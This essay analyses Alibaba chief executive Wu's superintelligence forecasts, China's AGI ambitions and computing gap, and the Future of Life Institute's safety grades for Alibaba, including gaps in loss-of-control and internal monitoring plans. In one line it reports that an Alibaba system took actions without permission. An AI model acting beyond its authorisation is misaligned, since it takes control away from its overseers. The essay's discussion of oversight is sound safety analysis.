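CSET, Toner's research center, argues that China is developing practical applications without reducing its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. It says China is backing several approaches, including brain-inspired AI, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists consider the embodied approach the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, so in their view a factory robot is both a useful product and part of an AGI experiment.

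This weakens the inference from AI+, because a plan to put AI into factories could serve either purpose. But it would also make almost any robotics policy an AGI policy, so it matters whether the government itself describes AGI as the aim.

China's leadership has briefly mentioned artificial general intelligence a few times. In spring 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for developing "artificial general intelligence". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a believer and a skeptic, treats this as the believer's best evidence. The skeptic points to an earlier national AI "megaproject" that spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold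 Washington an AI race*.

Transformer considers this wording cautious, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may only mean AI with many applications. The article also finds no concerted effort by the government to centralize computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. (Much of the article is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument.)

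The point about computing power is the most persuasive because it concerns what the Chinese government has done. If the government believed that AGI was close and would decide the balance of power, it probably would not leave the country's best chips spread among competing companies. The evidence is consistent with a government that is interested in AGI but is not racing to build it.

Even the push for applications can produce less than the targets suggest. Shortly before Wu's speech, Afra Wang visited a government-led AI accelerator in Shanghai, where a "smart mirror" checked whether people had spread their sunscreen evenly. She thought such products existed mainly to satisfy policy directives and funding requirements.

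Wu does not speak for the government, so the speech is weak evidence about whether the state is directing companies to build superintelligence, though it may show that the state tolerates their talking about it. If large companies had spent years afraid of saying the wrong thing, Wu presumably did not expect trouble for predicting superintelligence at Alibaba's biggest event of the year.

### What computing power allows

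At AGI-Next, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at less than 20%, and called even that "highly optimistic", according to OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*. The main reason was computing power. Speakers estimated that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Chinese companies therefore had to devote their computing power to current projects.

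Spending figures support the same conclusion. In June 2026, Brookings' Kyle Chan cited estimates that US spending on data centers and computing infrastructure would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Alibaba's capital spending in the two quarters to September 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of about $33 billion. Around 30 companies would have to spend at that rate to match the projected US total, and Alibaba is one of China's biggest spenders.

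The ratio is similar for investment in AI companies. Sheehan found that Chinese AI companies had raised $5.7 billion in 2025 by early September, compared with around $100 billion for AI companies elsewhere. These figures leave out most of what large companies spend on their own data centers, so they are a better measure of funding for startups than of spending by Alibaba.

The gap in model quality is much smaller. R. David Edelman, speaking on the same Brookings podcast as Chan, said estimates of the American lead ranged from 3 to 18 months. Xue presented a chart on which Chinese models were catching up, while Tang warned that the gap might be widening. A company with much less computing power can stay fairly close if others have already found which methods work, because it can skip many of the failed experiments. It loses that advantage once it tries to go first. Self-improvement could make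 the shortage of computing power worse, because models that do research also need computers to run their experiments.

Scarcity also makes it harder to judge Chinese companies' ambitions by their products. A company with no interest in AGI would concentrate on useful products, but so would one that wanted AGI and could not afford the training runs. Kwan Yee Ng of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their restraint may therefore be due more to limited resources than to a lack of interest in AGI. Their use of additional chips would be better evidence. If they put most of them into long-term research, as ByteDance promised to do with a share of its own, the common view that they have little interest in AGI would be wrong.

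Wu's speech could not show how much computing power Alibaba would have, because that depended partly on decisions in Washington, such as the tightening of export controls in November 2026. Chan had thought in June that the controls then in place were slowing Chinese developers in the near term, while giving China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

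## What the speech leaves out about risk

Near the end of the 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and went on to talk about productivity. He did not discuss whether people could lose control of such a system or how someone might deliberately misuse it.

### Living with superintelligence

Wu used the programmer of 2025 to illustrate life after ASI. In Geopolitechs' translation, a programmer gives a coding tool a single instruction and it builds the whole system overnight. Wu expected other work to change in the same way. With agents and robots always running, and perhaps the equivalent of 100 GPUs supporting each person, ten hours of work would produce 10 or even 100 times as much as before. He expected new demands to follow, as they had after earlier technological revolutions, and humanity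 to be stronger than at any time in history.

In the second stage, for which Wu mentioned "human-defined goals", a person gives orders and a machine carries them out. He did not repeat the phrase for the third stage, in which models redesign themselves. He also did not explain who would set their goals by then, who would approve a change, or who could stop the process. He compared ASI to electricity, which multiplied people's physical strength, but electricity has no goals that could conflict with its users' goals.

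The programmer can also run the finished program and reject it if it fails. Someone who receives a plan from a system that surpasses human cognition may be unable to judge the plan, and would then have to trust that system or ask another one.

Continual learning makes checking even harder. A developer can test a model before release and then keep its parameters fixed, so the results still apply to the model people use. Wu proposed that every interaction adjust the parameters, and he presented this only as an advantage. Customers would soon be using a model that nobody had tested in its current form, unless the developer tested it continually or limited how far it could change.

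Wu didn't mention misuse either, though an AI "super scientist" that can design medicines could probably help design weapons. Releasing models openly adds to this problem, because people who download a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and Alibaba cannot take it back.

A few phrases come close to discussing risk. Wu said that self-learning models would "correct biases", but the models would be correcting themselves, and he may only have meant ordinary errors. He also said that accessing models over the internet does not protect privacy well enough. He imagined humanity pressing "the accelerator" at the point where AI surpasses people, but did not say how anyone would slow down.

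### Would an American executive have said more?

NBC News chose odd examples when it suggested that Anthropic's Dario Amodei or xAI's Elon Musk might have given the same speech, promising a utopia while avoiding the darker questions. Both have spoken about AI's dangers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance of catastrophe and Musk's 2014 remark that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat".

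Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, is a better match for Wu. At a summit in Paris in 2025, he said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Like Alibaba, Google sells cloud computing and develops its own models. But the leaders of its laboratory, Google DeepMind, regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews. Alibaba could also have had other leaders discuss these risks, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company's leaders and official communications rarely mention them.

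NBC also contrasted Wu's speech with OpenAI's May 2023 statement on governing superintelligence. Like Wu, OpenAI predicted superintelligence, but its statement also called for international coordination and an agency focused on reducing existential risk.

But such statements are a poor guide to what a company will do later. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Alibaba's safety work is therefore better evidence of what the company will do than Wu's silence about risk.

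### Alibaba's grades

The institute gave Alibaba Cloud a D- in December 2025, with a score of 0.98 out of 4.3, the lowest of eight companies. In July 2026 it received another D-, with a score of 0.87, and came sixth of nine. Its rank improved despite the lower score because xAI and DeepSeek dropped below it. The French company Mistral joined the ratings in last place. Both times, Alibaba got an F for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control or misuse.

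For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. The experts graded areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

| Area, July 2026 | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
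| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The institute found no public existential safety strategy from Alibaba, or plan for monitoring and controlling models the company uses internally. It counted four Alibaba papers on preventing extreme risks, compared with 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, and none from Z.ai or DeepSeek.

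The missing plan for internal use matters most for Wu's third stage, because a model that revises its own training does so inside the company, before customers or regulators see the result. Alibaba's 2026 experiment with Qwen3.8-Max was this kind of work. Engineers may have watched it closely, but without a published plan, outsiders cannot know what would have made them stop it.

### What the grades can miss

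The institute relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. In April 2026 it sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer.

Z.ai replied, and its answers described measures that a search of public information can miss. It said it had an internal strategy for existential risk, kept records of all internal use of its models, and monitored suspicious outputs as they appeared. Alibaba may have similar measures. But Z.ai also got an F for existential safety and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba overall, so a reply might not have helped Alibaba much.

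An F also covers a wide range. Meta received one despite nine safety papers and a published framework that includes loss of control.

The institute is not neutral about Wu's goal either. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Endorsing the statement is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that wants to build ASI could hardly endorse it. Some other evidence has little to do with superintelligence. For example, reviewers cited Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault as evidence on governance.

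The institute did try to be fair to Chinese companies. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing, and the whole panel received a briefing on Chinese regulation. These objections also apply more to the overall score than to the F for existential safety, which depends largely on whether a company has published a plan.

### Safety documents and commitments

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and how it will respond if a model has them. Alibaba has not, but it has signed a Chinese industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, whose signatories promise to prepare for security incidents and disclose their safety measures. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

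Alibaba has partly kept its promise of disclosure, which is specific enough to check. Reviewers thought it was more open than its peers about its models' tendency toward misalignment, or behavior that developers or users don't intend. They also found its safety test results better than expected. An Alibaba system once took actions without permission, and reviewers considered the company's response adequate. The Qwen team and Alibaba's security department both work on safety.

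All of this concerns Alibaba's current models. The company's C- for current harms was its best grade, well above Meta's D-. Alibaba appears to treat safety as a normal part of making a product, without having shown any preparation for the superintelligence its chief executive predicts.

### Why Wu might have kept quiet

The occasion probably accounts for some of Wu's silence about risk. He was speaking to developers and customers, with investors paying attention, and a warning about losing control of AI would not have helped him sell agents. But he brought up coexistence himself, so he could easily have added a sentence about safety. The occasion also can't explain why Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks elsewhere, or why the company ignored a survey on the subject.

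Wu may also have left out risk because he isn't worried about it. Alibaba Cloud's founder, Wang Jian, sounds untroubled. In September 2026 he said that AI will not, cannot and should not replace people, according to 第一财经's *阿里云创始人王坚最新发声* (2026). He compared AI to the telescope, which lets people see farther than the naked eye but is still a human tool. Anyone who thinks of AI this way has little reason to plan for losing control of it. But the comparison fits Wu's view less well than Wang's, because Wu describes AI that improves itself, unlike a telescope.

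A third possibility is that Alibaba leaves safety to the state. Chinese companies must follow binding rules on AI, and often adapt to draft rules before they take effect. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why they make few voluntary commitments. Alibaba also helped write the national standard for labeling AI-generated content. Reviewers criticized this deference as "complete passivity", but the institute used the same wording for Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so the criticism is not specific to Alibaba.

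This division of labor makes sense for today's products but works badly for superintelligence. The institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. Companies have to report incidents to the authorities, but the requirement mainly covers unlawful content. Alibaba may be waiting for the state to deal with loss of control, but the state has so far offered only principles.

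### Concern elsewhere in China

Nine days before Wu's speech, China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that AI "must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans".

Some official references to control do not concern this danger. The institute's evidence on existential safety also includes Xi Jinping's call for an "independent, controllable" system of AI hardware and software. Xi was talking about chips and basic software, and in Chinese technology policy that phrase usually means not depending on foreign suppliers.

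Some Chinese developers have expressed more concern about AI's risks than Wu did. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, a month after the speech. DeepSeek's Chen Deli told a state-backed technology conference that AI would eventually free people from all work, which "will actually shake society to its core". Chen worried about social upheaval rather than loss of control, but he was much less cheerful than Wu about the same prospect.

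杨庆峰 and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence, for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference. Their advisers came from institutions such as Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

Chinese companies still have to be careful in public. Beijing reportedly told DeepSeek in 2025 not to speak to the media without approval. But the premier and the internet regulator were themselves warning about control of AI, so Wu could surely have mentioned it. Doing so might not have changed anything at Alibaba, since Z.ai has kept developing advanced models after its chief executive signed the call for a ban.

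### Machines that do 99.9% of the thinking

At the next Apsara Conference, on September 22, 2026, Wu estimated that machines did less than 3% as much thinking as humans, and forecast that they would do 1,000 times as much. Machines would then do about 99.9% of all thinking. If the amount of human thinking stayed the same, machine thinking would have to grow more than 33,000-fold to reach that level.

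Wu supported the forecast by comparing thinking to physical work, 99.9% of which he said machines already do, according to Yicai Global. People still control that work because they decide what the machines are for. But thinking includes making those decisions and checking whether they were right. If machines did 1,000 times as much thinking as people, humans could examine only a tiny part of it themselves and would have to rely on other machines for the rest. The forecast therefore makes oversight a larger problem than it was in the 2025 speech.

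Wu ended with the same optimism as the year before, saying that "the more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become". 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026), a blogger's account of the keynote, includes a comparison with the camera, which freed painters from having to paint exact likenesses rather than replacing them. But painters could ignore the camera, while a society that has handed nearly all its thinking to AI could not easily take it back.

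李 reports that Wu said AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values, which is the closest he came to discussing safety in the published accounts. AI researchers use "align" to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend. But Wu was talking about models that understand voices, images and facial expressions, so he probably meant AI that is easier to deal with. Neither Yicai Global nor 澎湃新闻 mentions control or misuse, although news reports leave out much of any keynote.

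Six weeks later, Li Qiang told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that machines were becoming more like people while people were becoming more like machines. A commentator in 浙江日报 took this as a warning about losing human agency and urged readers not to outsource all their thinking. Li was not answering Wu, but the commentator's advice is hard to reconcile with the future Wu described, in which people do 0.1% of the thinking.

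American executives were by then calling for a slowdown. The Associated Press' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) reported Wu's announcements alongside such appeals from Amodei and others, who were also warning that Chinese AI threatened the United States. Wu had an obvious reason to distrust a proposal from competitors who were ahead of him and called his country a threat.

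Wu's opinion still matters. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, they made it conditional on several leading companies in both China and the United States stopping at once, under terms each side could verify. Alibaba would be an obvious candidate for such an agreement because it plans to build much larger models.
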